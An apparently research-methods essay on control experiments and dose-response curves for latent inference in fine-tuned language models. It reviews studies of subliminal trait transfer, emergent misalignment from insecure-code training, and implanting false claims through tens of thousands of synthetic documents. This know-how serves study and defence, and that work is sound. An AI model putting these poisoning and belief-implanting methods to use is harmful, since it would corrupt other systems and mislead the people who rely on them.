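1. Remove the documents that compare the hidden cities with one another from both training sets, because they would need separate treatment.
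2. Keep the five phrasings of each question together, so that the scrambled data does not give several conflicting answers to the same question.
3. For each code, deal its distances out at random among the known cities. Sydney might keep its 16,900 kilometres while Melbourne receives the 6,500 that belonged to Nairobi.
4. Deal out the compass directions in the same way.
5. For each code, search the globe for the point that best fits the scrambled distances. If the typical error is not in the thousands of kilometres, deal again.
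6. Fine-tune fresh copies of the model on both sets with the same settings, number of documents and number of runs, and ask both the same questions.

After step 3, City 50337 lies 16,900 kilometres from Sydney and 6,500 from Melbourne. Sydney and Melbourne are far too close together for any point on Earth to be at both distances.

An alternative, which preserves different statistics, is to keep each distance with its known city and shuffle the codes. For example, the documents about Sydney keep its distances to the five hidden cities, but the codes are randomly reassigned among those distances, with a new shuffle for each known city.

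| Statistic | Distances shuffled among known cities | Distances shuffled among codes |
|---|---|---|
| How often each word and number occurs | Survives | Survives |
| Which known cities occur with each code | Survives | Survives |
| Which distances occur with each code | Survives | Lost |
| Which distances occur with each known city | Lost | Survives |
| Similar distances for neighbouring cities | Lost | Mostly lost |
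| One location that fits all the distances | Lost | Lost |

If a model trained on distances shuffled among known cities still named Paris for City 50337, it could not have inferred the answer from the city's location. It might have used the gap in the map, the range of distances, or the fame of Paris. Shuffling distances among codes tests whether the model links "Sydney" and "16,900" to Paris through travel pages in its pretraining data. The link would remain but would no longer be tied to one code, so a model that relied on it should say "Paris" about equally often for all five codes.

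### Parity and single-word statistics

In some tasks the words alone barely help predict the output, so there is less need for a scrambled control. Suppose that X1 = 1, X2 = 1 and X3 = 0, and that the training data contains every sum of one or more different variables, with output 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Each variable appears in two sums with output 1 and two with output 0, so knowing that a particular variable is present doesn't help predict the output.

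| Formula | Output |
|---|---|
| X1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 |
| X3 | 0 |
| X1 + X2 | 0 |
| X1 + X3 | 1 |
| X2 + X3 | 1 |
| X1 + X2 + X3 | 0 |

Each variable occurs in four formulas, two of which have the output 1, even though X3 has a different value from X1 and X2. Of the three formulas without a given variable, two have the output 1, whichever variable is missing. A model that only counted which words occur with which outputs therefore could not tell the variables apart.

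However, the formulas with a single variable state its value outright, so an experimenter would want to withhold them. X1 and X2 then each occur in three formulas, one of which has the output 1. X3 also occurs in three, two of which have the output 1. A model that relied on word counts would conclude that X3 is 1 and the other two are 0, which is wrong for all three variables. Withholding the single-variable formulas makes the test stronger, because a correct answer now goes against the word counts.

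The real Parity Learning data comes close to the balanced case. The researchers drew the four to six variables in each formula with replacement, so a variable can repeat. The presence of any one variable changes the expected share of 1s by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Drawing variables with replacement lets single-variable formulas back in. In A + A + B + B + C, the repeated variables cancel and the output is the value of C. About 18% of all five-variable formulas reduce to one variable this way. If the three lengths are equally common, that is about 6% of the training documents, or some 1,900 out of 32,000. A model would still have to learn that pairs cancel, but a stricter version of the task would leave these formulas out.

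### Controls that break only the pairing

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) built an unusually exact matched control in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*. They trained a "teacher" model to write better code, then asked it thousands of questions unrelated to code, each a choice between two ordinary words such as "jacket" and "tie". A "student" that started as a copy of the same original model became better at programming after training on 5,664 of these one-word answers.

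The researchers trained the control student on the same questions but reassigned the answers. Each word occurred exactly as often as before and agreed with the teacher's real choice on exactly half of the questions. They grouped the questions by how close the original model was to a tie. Within each group, they kept the same number of answers that differed from that model's choice. Since a word could be assigned only to a question that offered it, they used an optimisation program to find an assignment that met all the conditions.

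On a set of programming problems, the real student scored 51.2%, the control student 45.9% and the original model 43.3%. The pairing of questions and answers therefore accounts for about 5.3 points of the improvement, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 9.6. Without the control student, the estimate would have been 7.9 points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five new teachers, the real student outscored the control student in all 15 pairs.

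Another line of research uses numbers instead of words. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a teacher instructed to love dragons writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them becomes more likely to name the dragon as its favourite animal. The standard control uses numbers written by the same teacher without the instruction.

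This control can have an effect of its own. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, measured the probability of the chosen animal in five models. On average across the models, it rose by 3.0 percentage points after training on numbers from the animal-loving teacher and by 0.03 points after the control training. But when the teachers wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead, the control training lowered the probability by an average of 0.75 points in one model, Qwen2.5-3B, while the animal-loving teacher's solutions raised it by 1.03. The amount of variation under control training depended strongly on the animal's initial probability. For the city task, this suggests comparing each hidden city with its own control, since Paris and Lagos are unlikely to start out equally probable.

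### Keeping the frequencies and nothing else

A control can instead keep one surface statistic and test how much of the effect remains. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's sequences. They then took sequences from a model without the bias and replaced every number with a random draw weighted by those frequencies. The new numbers had no connection with the prompt or with one another.

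In three versions of Pythia-160M, a small language model, these sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect across four traits. In four versions of the larger OLMo-1B, they produced only 5% to 36% for the one trait tested. So the same kind of data can work mostly through number frequencies in one model and mostly through something else in another. If a matched control for the city task changed how often each distance occurred, that change alone might explain why the control didn't produce "Paris".

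An experimenter can also remove structure in stages. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) fine-tuned models on answers with explanations, then replaced the explanations with meaningless tokens. Models trained on shuffled tokens did better than models trained on fully random ones, so some of the benefit may not have come from readable explanations.

### Insecure code and the problem of phrasing

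Researchers have also trained matched controls for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training such as fine-tuning on insecure code. One control used secure code. In the other, the "educational" control, users requested insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as testing a security scanner. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), neither control produced the broad harmful behaviour.

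The secure-code control shows that training on programming is not enough to cause the change. The educational control contains exactly the same answers as the harmful version, so it shows that training on insecure code is not enough either. But its requests contain extra words about teaching or testing, so this control changes the surface of the data as well as the apparent intention.

Giordani found that the two sets of insecure code would push the model's weights in unrelated or even opposite directions, even though their answers were identical. Some of that opposition could come from the calculation, because Giordani subtracted a shared average before comparing the directions, which tends to make two distinct groups look opposed however they differ.

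*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 13 harmful datasets and eight models. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts and harmless answers. The controls caused almost no increase in harmful behaviour, so the test questions were not simply provoking harmful answers from any fine-tuned model. However, the researchers ran each combination only once. They gave each harmful run and its control the same random seed, but the two runs diverge as soon as their answers differ, so chance could still affect any single comparison.

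Even datasets with the same meaning can have different effects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated model features linked to harmful characters. They turned some of these pages into questions and answers in two ways. In one version, a model cleaned up the human-written text but kept its content and tone, and in the other, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

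Models fine-tuned on the human-written version gave harmful answers at most 4.6% of the time. The model with that rate, Gemma 3 27B, gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When fine-tuned on the newly written version, it gave harmful answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones less than 10% of the time. Both versions consisted of questions and answers, so the difference must lie in how the answers were structured or phrased. Measurement could also explain part of the difference, because the researchers didn't count incoherent answers as harmful.

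They also generated questions and answers from randomly chosen pages. These made Gemma 3 harmful 4.0% of the time and the smaller Gemma 2 9B 3.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% and 6.3% for the selected pages. The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from the content of the pages. That fits Gemma 3, but in Gemma 2 the random pages produced more than half of the effect. In the city task, the scrambled documents should therefore use the same sentence templates as the real ones. If another model rewrote them to make the false distances sound natural, the control would no longer isolate the effect of the location.

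### When scrambled data is harder to learn

Scrambling the distances also makes them harder to learn. Once a model treats City 50337 as Paris, that one link predicts all 500 distances. With scrambled data, it has to memorise 500 unrelated numbers for each code. It will probably end training with a higher loss, meaning that it gives the training answers a lower probability. If it then fails to name Paris, that could be because it learned less from training in general, or because fitting the scrambled data damaged its other abilities.

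Randomly permuting the labels is an extreme control. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) trained a classifier to sort pairs of concepts into three kinds of relation, then repeated the training with permuted labels. Accuracy fell to about a third, which is chance level. This is a useful check that the answers had not leaked into the test, but no learner could beat chance on new pairs with random labels, so the drop is little evidence of what the classifier learned from the real labels.

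The word-choice experiment avoided much of this problem because Zhang and colleagues used only questions for which the original model gave each of the two words a relative probability between 48% and 52%. A reassigned answer was therefore about as easy to learn at the start as a real one. Questions about distances can't be selected this way, because the model has already learned a lot about geography.

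The usual remedy is to save copies of both models throughout training and compare a real and a scrambled model with the same training loss. But the scrambled model will need more training to reach that loss, or the real model will have to stop earlier, perhaps before it has identified the city. It is therefore best to report the comparison both at equal loss and after equal amounts of training. If only the real model names Paris in both cases, the difficulty of the scrambled data is unlikely to explain the difference.

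General damage needs its own check. Both models should still be able to name a common food in Paris when the question uses the city's real name. Tang and colleagues made a similar check and found that longer training made students worse at ordinary language modelling whether or not the teacher was biased, but only students of biased teachers acquired the preference.

Another solution is to use false data that is easy to learn, such as distances to a point in the South Pacific more than 2,000 kilometres from land. These distances fit together, and neighbouring cities have similar ones, but there is no city at that point to name. Distances to a wrong city would be as easy to learn as the real ones, but they would give the model another city to infer. The ocean distances would have a different range, so they could not replace the scrambled data. If a model named a famous city for the ocean point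 as readily as it named Paris for City 50337, it would only have learned to attach famous names to codes. If the ocean distances took longer to learn than those from Paris, that would suggest the model had used what it already knew about Paris to learn the real ones.

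## How the effect grows with the amount of evidence

A scrambled control removes the structure of the training data. An experimenter can also keep the structure and vary the amount of data. A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect, such as how strongly a model favors a coin's true bias, against the amount of evidence in training.

If the model updates its beliefs, the effect should grow with the information in the evidence, so new coin flips should change its answers but another pass over old flips should not. If the model memorises its training examples, the effect should grow with repetition, because each pass makes the same examples easier to recall. Experimenters can distinguish the two by replacing repeated examples with new ones, provided they know whether "more data" in each comparison means new examples or more repetition.

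### Four ways to train on more

An experimenter can add unique examples, repeat old ones, take more training steps (updates of the weights) or make the examples more varied. Three of these are tied together:

unique examples × passes through them = training steps × examples per step

Doubling the unique examples in a single training pass also doubles the training steps, unless the experimenter adds unrelated text to the smaller training set to equalize the steps.

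In the Coins task, the number of training documents was much larger than the number of distinct texts. For each run, Treutlein and colleagues used 6,000 documents, 1,500 for each of four coins, and trained on them for four epochs. The documents contained only 120 distinct texts, because each coin had 15 phrasings with two possible outcomes. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, each phrasing appeared in 80 documents with heads and 20 with tails.

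These identical texts are independent evidence because each records a separate flip. Deleting duplicate documents, a common way to clean training data, would leave only one copy of each outcome and make all four coins look fair. The three extra passes contain no new evidence, but the text doesn't show whether a flip is old or new.

| Change in training | Steps | Belief updating predicts | Memorising predicts |
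|---|---|---|---|
| 500 flips once → 1,000 flips once | Double | Stronger effect | No better recall of each example |
| 500 flips once → the same 500 twice | Double | No change | Stronger effect |
| 500 flips twice → 1,000 flips once | Same | Stronger effect | Weaker effect |

The last comparison is the most useful, because the number of steps stays the same and the two explanations predict opposite results.

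In practice, one pass may not extract everything the evidence contains, so a second can help even a model that updates its beliefs. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) trained small networks from scratch on made-up sentences that repeat three words in a new order. Networks trained on 4,000 sentences ten times learned the rule about as well as networks trained on 10,000 sentences four times. Both totals were 40,000 presentations, so repetition seems to have been about as good as new examples. However, the training method hid a different random selection of words on each pass, so each repetition was a slightly different exercise.

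*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with pretrained models. For the same number of presentations, training on 10,000 examples always gave a lower loss on held-back data than training on 5,000 examples with more passes. Extra passes also made Qwen3-8B worse at following instructions. It scored 0.73 on a test of this after two passes through customer-support data and 0.34 after eight. A dose-response curve that falls with more passes may therefore mean only that the model has become worse at answering questions.

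Variety and training time can even push a model in opposite directions. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small networks to predict draws from urns of coloured balls, among other tasks. A network can memorise the urns in its training data, or it can learn a general method that works for any urn. With more urns in training, the networks moved towards the general method. With a moderate number of urns and more training steps, they started near the general method and later moved towards memorising. The researchers could predict this with a formula for the log-odds of memorising over generalising:

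log-odds = γ × N^(1−α) × (advantage in loss) − (penalty for complexity)

Here N is the number of training steps, and γ and α are constants fitted to the data. Memorising predicts the training data better but is more complicated, so its advantage outweighs the penalty for complexity only after enough training. A general solution could therefore appear and then fade as training continues, with nothing else changed.

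### How much evidence a coin flip carries

The Coins task is the best of the five for a dose-response curve because each coin flip provides very little evidence on its own. In the Locations task, by contrast, three distances are normally enough to identify the hidden city, so going from 1,000 documents to 5,000 gives the model more training but hardly any evidence it still needs.

Suppose the bias is either 0.7 or 0.8. A head multiplies the odds on 0.8 by 8/7, and a tail multiplies them by 2/3. The average gain in log-odds for the true value is

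0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) ≈ 0.026 if the bias is 0.8

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028 if the bias is 0.7

These figures are in nats, the unit of log-odds with natural logarithms. Odds of 9 to 1 equal ln 9 ≈ 2.2 nats, so a learner starting from even odds needs about 80 flips on average to reach them.

*Connecting the Dots* gives a minimum of 122 flips because it uses a stricter standard: a learner has to choose the right bias 90% of the time. An average doesn't show how often unlucky sequences lead to the wrong choice. In 80 flips, a 0.8 coin lands heads 64 times on average and a 0.7 coin 56 times. The best dividing line is at about 60, and chance often shifts the count by four or more. Even the best rule would be wrong about 15% of the time after 80 flips, and reducing that to 10% takes 122 flips.

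The models had 1,500 flips for each coin, enough for an ideal learner to favour the right bias by about 10¹⁷ to 1. Their accuracy was still low because they all preferred 0.8. Only the strength of that preference showed which coin a model had been trained on, and it did so for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. If training had made no difference, even the most favourable dividing line would split eight models into the right groups of four only once in 70 tries. A few memorised documents would also be hard put to explain the results, because the best possible rule would be right only about 70% of the time with 20 flips.

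Other questions about the coins need less evidence, which makes it possible to compare several doses within one training run.

| Question | Values to tell apart | Flips for average odds of 9 to 1 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which side does the coin favour? | 0.7 and 0.3 | About 7 | Above baseline | Very good |
| Is it biased or fair? | 0.7 and 0.5 | About 26 | Failed | Very good |
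| How strong is the bias? | 0.7 and 0.8 | About 80 | Above baseline but low | The same |

The researchers tested the first of these in several ways. In one, the model had to bet either 25 or 75 on heads, so the right bet depended on which side the coin favoured.

If a lack of evidence caused the failures, a model that cannot tell biased coins from fair ones should also be unable to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8. GPT-3.5 failed the first task, but its preferences showed which of the two biases its training coin had. It had evidently learned enough from the flips to answer the easier question, but could not use what it had learned to do so.

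The models exaggerated the biases, giving about 0.82 for a true 0.7 and 0.97 for a true 0.8. Counting the four passes as new evidence would not explain this, because it would make a learner more certain that the bias is 0.8 without pushing the estimate towards 0.97. The researchers suggest that earlier training on human preferences may have made the models' probabilities too extreme, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something undisclosed.

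These results can't show how the effect grows with the amount of evidence, because every run used the same number of flips. Treutlein and colleagues left the question of how many examples a model needs to future work. An experimenter could answer it by training models on 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 flips. At each size, some models would see a 0.7 coin and the others a 0.8 coin. Subtracting the two groups' log-odds for 0.8 over 0.7 cancels any general preference for 0.8. For an ideal learner, this difference would grow by about 5.4 nats per hundred flips. It would probably grow much more slowly for a real model, but a steady rise would still suggest that the model was combining evidence across flips.

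### Implanting false claims with more and more documents

The most detailed dose-response results come from research on synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not* to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Because the documents assert the claim, the model doesn't have to infer it from scattered evidence, so the results bear on latent inference only by analogy.

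The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Another was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A subtler technical falsehood was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, and the least plausible claims included an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world where it was true, and a language model turned the description into articles, textbook passages and other documents. The usual training set had 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

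For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the researchers asked the model directly for the temperature, either as an open question or with the true and false answers as options. They also tested it indirectly by asking it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial kitchen or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In further tests, they put the model under pressure, for example by telling it that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim. A judge model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

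For most claims, training on the full set of documents changed the models' performance on indirect tasks as well as their direct answers, and the effect persisted when the models were given arguments against the claims. The effect was weaker for the least plausible claims, especially under scrutiny. Stating the claims in a prompt also affected the indirect tasks, but the models often stopped asserting the claims under pressure. Even the original model often gave the false answer for some plausible claims about recent events, so a dose-response curve needs a point at zero documents.

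The researchers then trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models' answers typically began to agree with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and agreement with the least plausible claims kept rising beyond that range. But more documents also meant more training steps. At eight documents per step, one pass through 2,000 documents takes 250 steps, and one pass through 40,000 takes 5,000.

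In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of steps fixed and reduced the number of unique documents, so the model saw each one more often. For the more plausible claims, using far fewer documents did not weaken the effect. This suggests that the small training sets in the first experiment had mostly provided too little training rather than too little evidence. But belief in one implausible claim fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers used 2,000 unique documents instead of 40,000.

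They also changed the variety of the documents while keeping the total at 40,000. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the same description. At the other, the documents came from many different writing instructions. Variety made little difference to direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. An experimenter who asked only direct questions would conclude that variety doesn't matter, and might mistake a well-rehearsed statement for a belief that the model can use. (The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect.)

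Training instilled a false claim more successfully when the original model already gave it a higher probability. Before training, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This accounted for about 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims (r² near 0.6 on most measures). The model's own plausibility ratings, from 1 to 10, predicted success less well. The result fits the prediction that less plausible values need more evidence, but implausible claims also contradict more of what the model has already learned, which could weaken them in other ways.

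Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, that surprising text has a larger effect. They trained models on single texts, inserting each into 20 to 40 consecutive training steps. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water. This spread occurred mostly when the model, before training, had given the key word in the text a probability below about one in a thousand.

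The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues measured how much a word's probability rose, while Slocum and colleagues measured how far the model believed a claim after training. Belief in an implausible claim can rise a lot and still be weak, so a dose-response curve should show the starting point as well as the change. In the vermilion example, a few dozen repetitions made a word more common in unrelated answers even though there was nothing for the model to infer, so this kind of effect can come from a shortcut.

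### When a smooth rise looks like a threshold

An effect that appears between 2,000 and 10,000 documents can come from steady growth rather than a threshold. Suppose a model starts with log-odds of −4 on a claim and gains 1 nat for every thousand documents. The probability it assigns to the claim would be about 12% after 2,000 documents and above 99% after 10,000, although its log-odds rose at a constant rate.

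| Documents | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 2,000 | −2 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 40,000 | 36 | Nearly 100% |

The evidence adds up at a constant rate, but most of the change in probability happens between the second and third doses. If the experimenter recorded only the model's most probable answer, the curve would jump from 0% to 100% at 4,000 documents. Bigelow and colleagues saw this kind of sudden change with examples in the prompt, although the log-odds rose smoothly.

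The vertical axis should therefore show log-odds, and the horizontal axis should show the number of independent pieces of evidence on a linear scale. Additive evidence then gives a straight line. If the line flattens, the experimenter can plot the gain in log-odds against the amount of evidence on logarithmic axes, where a power law such as N^(1−α) gives a straight line with a slope of 1−α. The normal-curve scale that Mukherjee and colleagues used is hard to tell apart from log-odds except at extreme probabilities, but independent evidence adds only in log-odds.

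Log-odds require accurate estimates of small probabilities. If none of 100 sampled answers is correct, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity. Similarly, when Treutlein and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about cities, OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, so they counted all others as zero. That makes little difference to an average probability, but it would erase the beginning of a log-odds curve, where the probability of the correct answer is rising but still small.

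Some theories predict a sharp threshold. According to the linguist Charles Yang's Tolerance Principle, a learner adopts a rule only if the number of exceptions among N different examples is at most N/ln N. Sixteen examples can include five exceptions but not six, and experiments with 14-month-old infants have found a change at that point. For 4,000 examples, the limit is about 480. Friedman and colleagues found that their networks' accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant jump at the limit, and was often high well beyond it. They found the same for a much simpler rule, that a string of zeros and ones should begin with 1. These were small networks without pretraining, but because the change can be gradual, an experimenter needs to test several amounts of evidence on each side of a supposed threshold.

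A smooth average can also hide real jumps. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset part of a small pretrained model to random values 80 times and retrained each copy on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero on a multiple-choice test. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, all 80 scored at about the guessing level or higher. The average rose steadily because more copies reached the higher group, rather than because each copy improved a little.

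An average of 50% on the question about City 50337 could likewise mean that every run gives "Paris" a probability of one half, or that half the runs give it a probability of one and the other half zero. If the model is updating a belief, runs with the same evidence should end up with similar log-odds. Small differences in log-odds can still produce very different probabilities when the odds are near even, so the experimenter should also look for separate groups on the log-odds scale. Zhao and colleagues still found separate groups when they used a continuous measure of error.

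### Copies and independent evidence

Putting repeated evidence in the prompt is the easiest way to measure whether a model discounts it. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden fact with two possible values, three from each of two sources. Each report was correct with probability 0.65. The researchers varied how strongly one source's reports depended on each other, from separate observations to exact copies, and told the model all the relevant probabilities. They could therefore calculate exactly how much weight three agreeing reports from one source deserved.

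| Correlation between one source's reports | Second report adds | Third report adds | Correct total | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 (copies) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.91 |

A weight of 1 corresponds to one independent report, which multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.9. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 6.4, but three copies of the same report multiply them by only 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies almost like three independent reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol matched the correct weights almost exactly at the two intermediate levels. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to its starting probability, and at those levels it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserved.

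Instructing the models to count each source only once did not always help. When the reports were independent, the instruction made Opus and Sol less accurate, because they followed it and discarded good evidence. Deleting duplicate coin flips from a training set would discard good evidence in the same way.

Weighing copied reports correctly in a prompt does not show that a model will do so in fine-tuning. The models in this experiment had all six reports in view together, along with information about how the sources worked. In fine-tuning, each step uses only a few documents, and the algorithm does not check whether they repeat earlier ones. A model may also learn from its training data how much weight copies deserve. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) trained the same kind of network either on identical copies of an instruction or on independently varying versions. Depending on which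 they were trained on, the networks learned to treat the same number of instructions as different amounts of evidence.

The 40,000 documents about each false claim all came from one description, so a learner that knew their origin would treat them as a single source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that messages from AI agents that share a model or a source may contain much less independent information than their number suggests. The continued gains for implausible claims could therefore come from repetition in many different forms. But the models could not check where the documents came from, so treating them as separate reports was not obviously a mistake.

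Coins would allow a cleaner test if each document numbered the flip it reported, as in "flip 17 of KLS". Without the numbers, nothing would show that two reports described the same flip. One group of models would train on 100 flips, a second on three differently worded reports of each of the same 100, and a third on 300 separate flips. Flips of other coins would be added so that every group trained for the same number of steps. For an ideal learner, the gap in log-odds between models trained on 0.8 and 0.7 would be about 5.4 nats in the first two groups and 16 in the third. A model that only counted documents would show the same gap in the second group as in the third.

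A model using a shortcut could still pass this test by keeping a tally of the distinct flips and their outcomes. For a coin, the tally contains all the evidence about the bias, so its effect grows exactly as a belief's should. The experimenter therefore has to measure the curve with held-out formats, such as the bets, and check that the answer to each question changes at the amount of evidence that question requires. The model should need much less evidence to identify which side the coin favours than to distinguish a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8.

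## Training on evidence that conflicts

If every document about City 50337 points to Paris, a model that weighs the evidence and a model that repeats the most common answer will both name Paris, but they can differ when the documents conflict. An experimenter might calculate 3,000 distances from Paris and 2,000 from Tokyo, label them all "City 50337", and see which city the model names. The experimenter could vary the proportion of distances from each city, the reliability of the sources, and whether the minority documents agree with one another.

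| Outcome | Answers after 60% Paris and 40% Tokyo documents | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation by weight | Paris, more firmly as the total grows | A few strong documents can outweigh many weak ones |
| Majority copying | Paris about 60% of the time | Only the proportion matters |
| Separate answers by prompt style | Paris in one style of question, Tokyo in another | Rewording the question changes the city |
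| Blend | Somewhere in between, such as northern Siberia | The answers fit neither city |

When most documents say Paris, a model that weighs the conflicting evidence is easy to confuse with one that copies answer frequencies, because both favour Paris. Suppose the answer is either Paris or Tokyo, and each document is right with probability 0.6. Six documents for Paris and four for Tokyo leave a surplus of two, so the odds on Paris are 1.5², or 2.25 to 1. With sixty and forty, the surplus is twenty and the odds are over 3,000 to 1. A model that copies frequencies gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in both cases.

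This comparison only works with a held-out format. A learner that is certain about Paris should still expect 40% of new training documents to contain Tokyo's distances, so its answers to distance questions would look just like a copier's.

Differences in source reliability also help distinguish latent inference from shortcut learning. If one source is right 90% of the time and another 60%, a document from the better source multiplies the odds of its claim by 9, while five documents from the weaker source multiply the odds of the opposite claim by only 7.6. A model that counts documents would favor the claim made in the five, even though the single document is stronger evidence.

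Coins are a poor choice for this design because an equal mixture of flips from a coin with a bias of 0.8 and one with a bias of 0.2 looks like flips of a fair coin, so "fair" is a sensible conclusion. A function avoids this problem. If half the documents show it adding 4 and half show it adding 10, answering that it adds 7 is not sensible, because none of the documents show that.

### Learning which source to trust

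A model in training usually has to work out how reliable a source is from how well the source agrees with other documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether models do this. They call the effect implicit meta-learning, which means learning in ordinary training which kinds of text to absorb more strongly later. Their main experiment went as follows:

1. They took 4,000 famous people and gave most of them aliases, which were random strings such as "xyz".
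2. They wrote definitions that linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and put a tag of six random characters in front. One tag marked reliable definitions and another marked unreliable ones.
3. In the first stage, they fine-tuned the language model Pythia-2.8B on these definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases, five for each. If the definition had the reliable tag, the answers were true of the person it named. If it had the unreliable tag, they were false.
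4. In the second stage, they trained the model only on definitions, all for new aliases and new people. Some had the reliable tag, some the unreliable tag, and some a third tag that the model had never seen.
5. They asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition, whatever the tag.

Over 20 seeds, each with its own tags, aliases and division of people, the model did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant, and it was considerably larger when the questions asked for the name behind an alias instead of a fact such as nationality. The tags were random strings, so the difference must have come from the first stage. Doing better on these questions did not help the model fit the second-stage data, because that data contained no questions.

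The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model relied on whether a definition agreed with the answers about its alias. The tags had more influence as they became more reliable. At 95% reliability, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than it absorbed true definitions with the unreliable tag.

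An ideal learner would not do that, because five answers that are false of the named person should easily outweigh the tag's odds of 19 to 1 that the definition is true. The model may have failed to follow the answers partly because they never contained a name, so it could have learned one only from the definition. It had learned how reliable the sources were but did not combine this properly with the other evidence.

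On the question about the name, however, the model did better with definitions that had a new tag, never seen in training, than with those that had the reliable one. If it had learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done at least as well with that tag as with an unfamiliar one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, but in that version the two sets of definitions could affect each other's learning.

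Perhaps the first stage made the model learn less from both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. The gap between the two tags would then show distrust of the unreliable source more than trust in the reliable one. An experiment on source reliability therefore needs a neutral source for comparison.

The tags might also have acquired simple meanings, such as "is" and "is not". The researchers tried those words as tags and trained a model on the second-stage definitions alone. It learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested on the name, but not when tested on facts such as the person's country. The random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question, so simple meanings seem to explain only part of the effect.

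### Familiar marks of authority

Those tags had no meaning before training, but ordinary documents contain marks of authority that a model has encountered in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims with synthetic documents and tested whether such marks affected belief. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all, and found no difference in how strongly the model believed the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, though it also made many documents more generic. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with the invented world and stated the claim clearly.

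This does not contradict the experiment with tags. All the synthetic documents supported the same claim, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a dubious one. There may also have been too many documents for extra credibility to have a visible effect. If a model starts from even odds and reaches a belief of 98%, doubling the weight of every document raises that belief only to 99.96%. A better test would use between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, the range in which belief was still rising.

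Familiar features of a text mattered when sources disagreed. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting life stories. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ten biographies of each person, five with one story in one style and five with the other story in a different style. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to the two stories.

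| Styles in conflict | Share of statements on which the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |

The results varied widely by type of fact. The newspaper version beat the novel on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. When the researchers wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the newspaper version still won 64.8% of the time, so the model had not simply kept a separate answer for each style.

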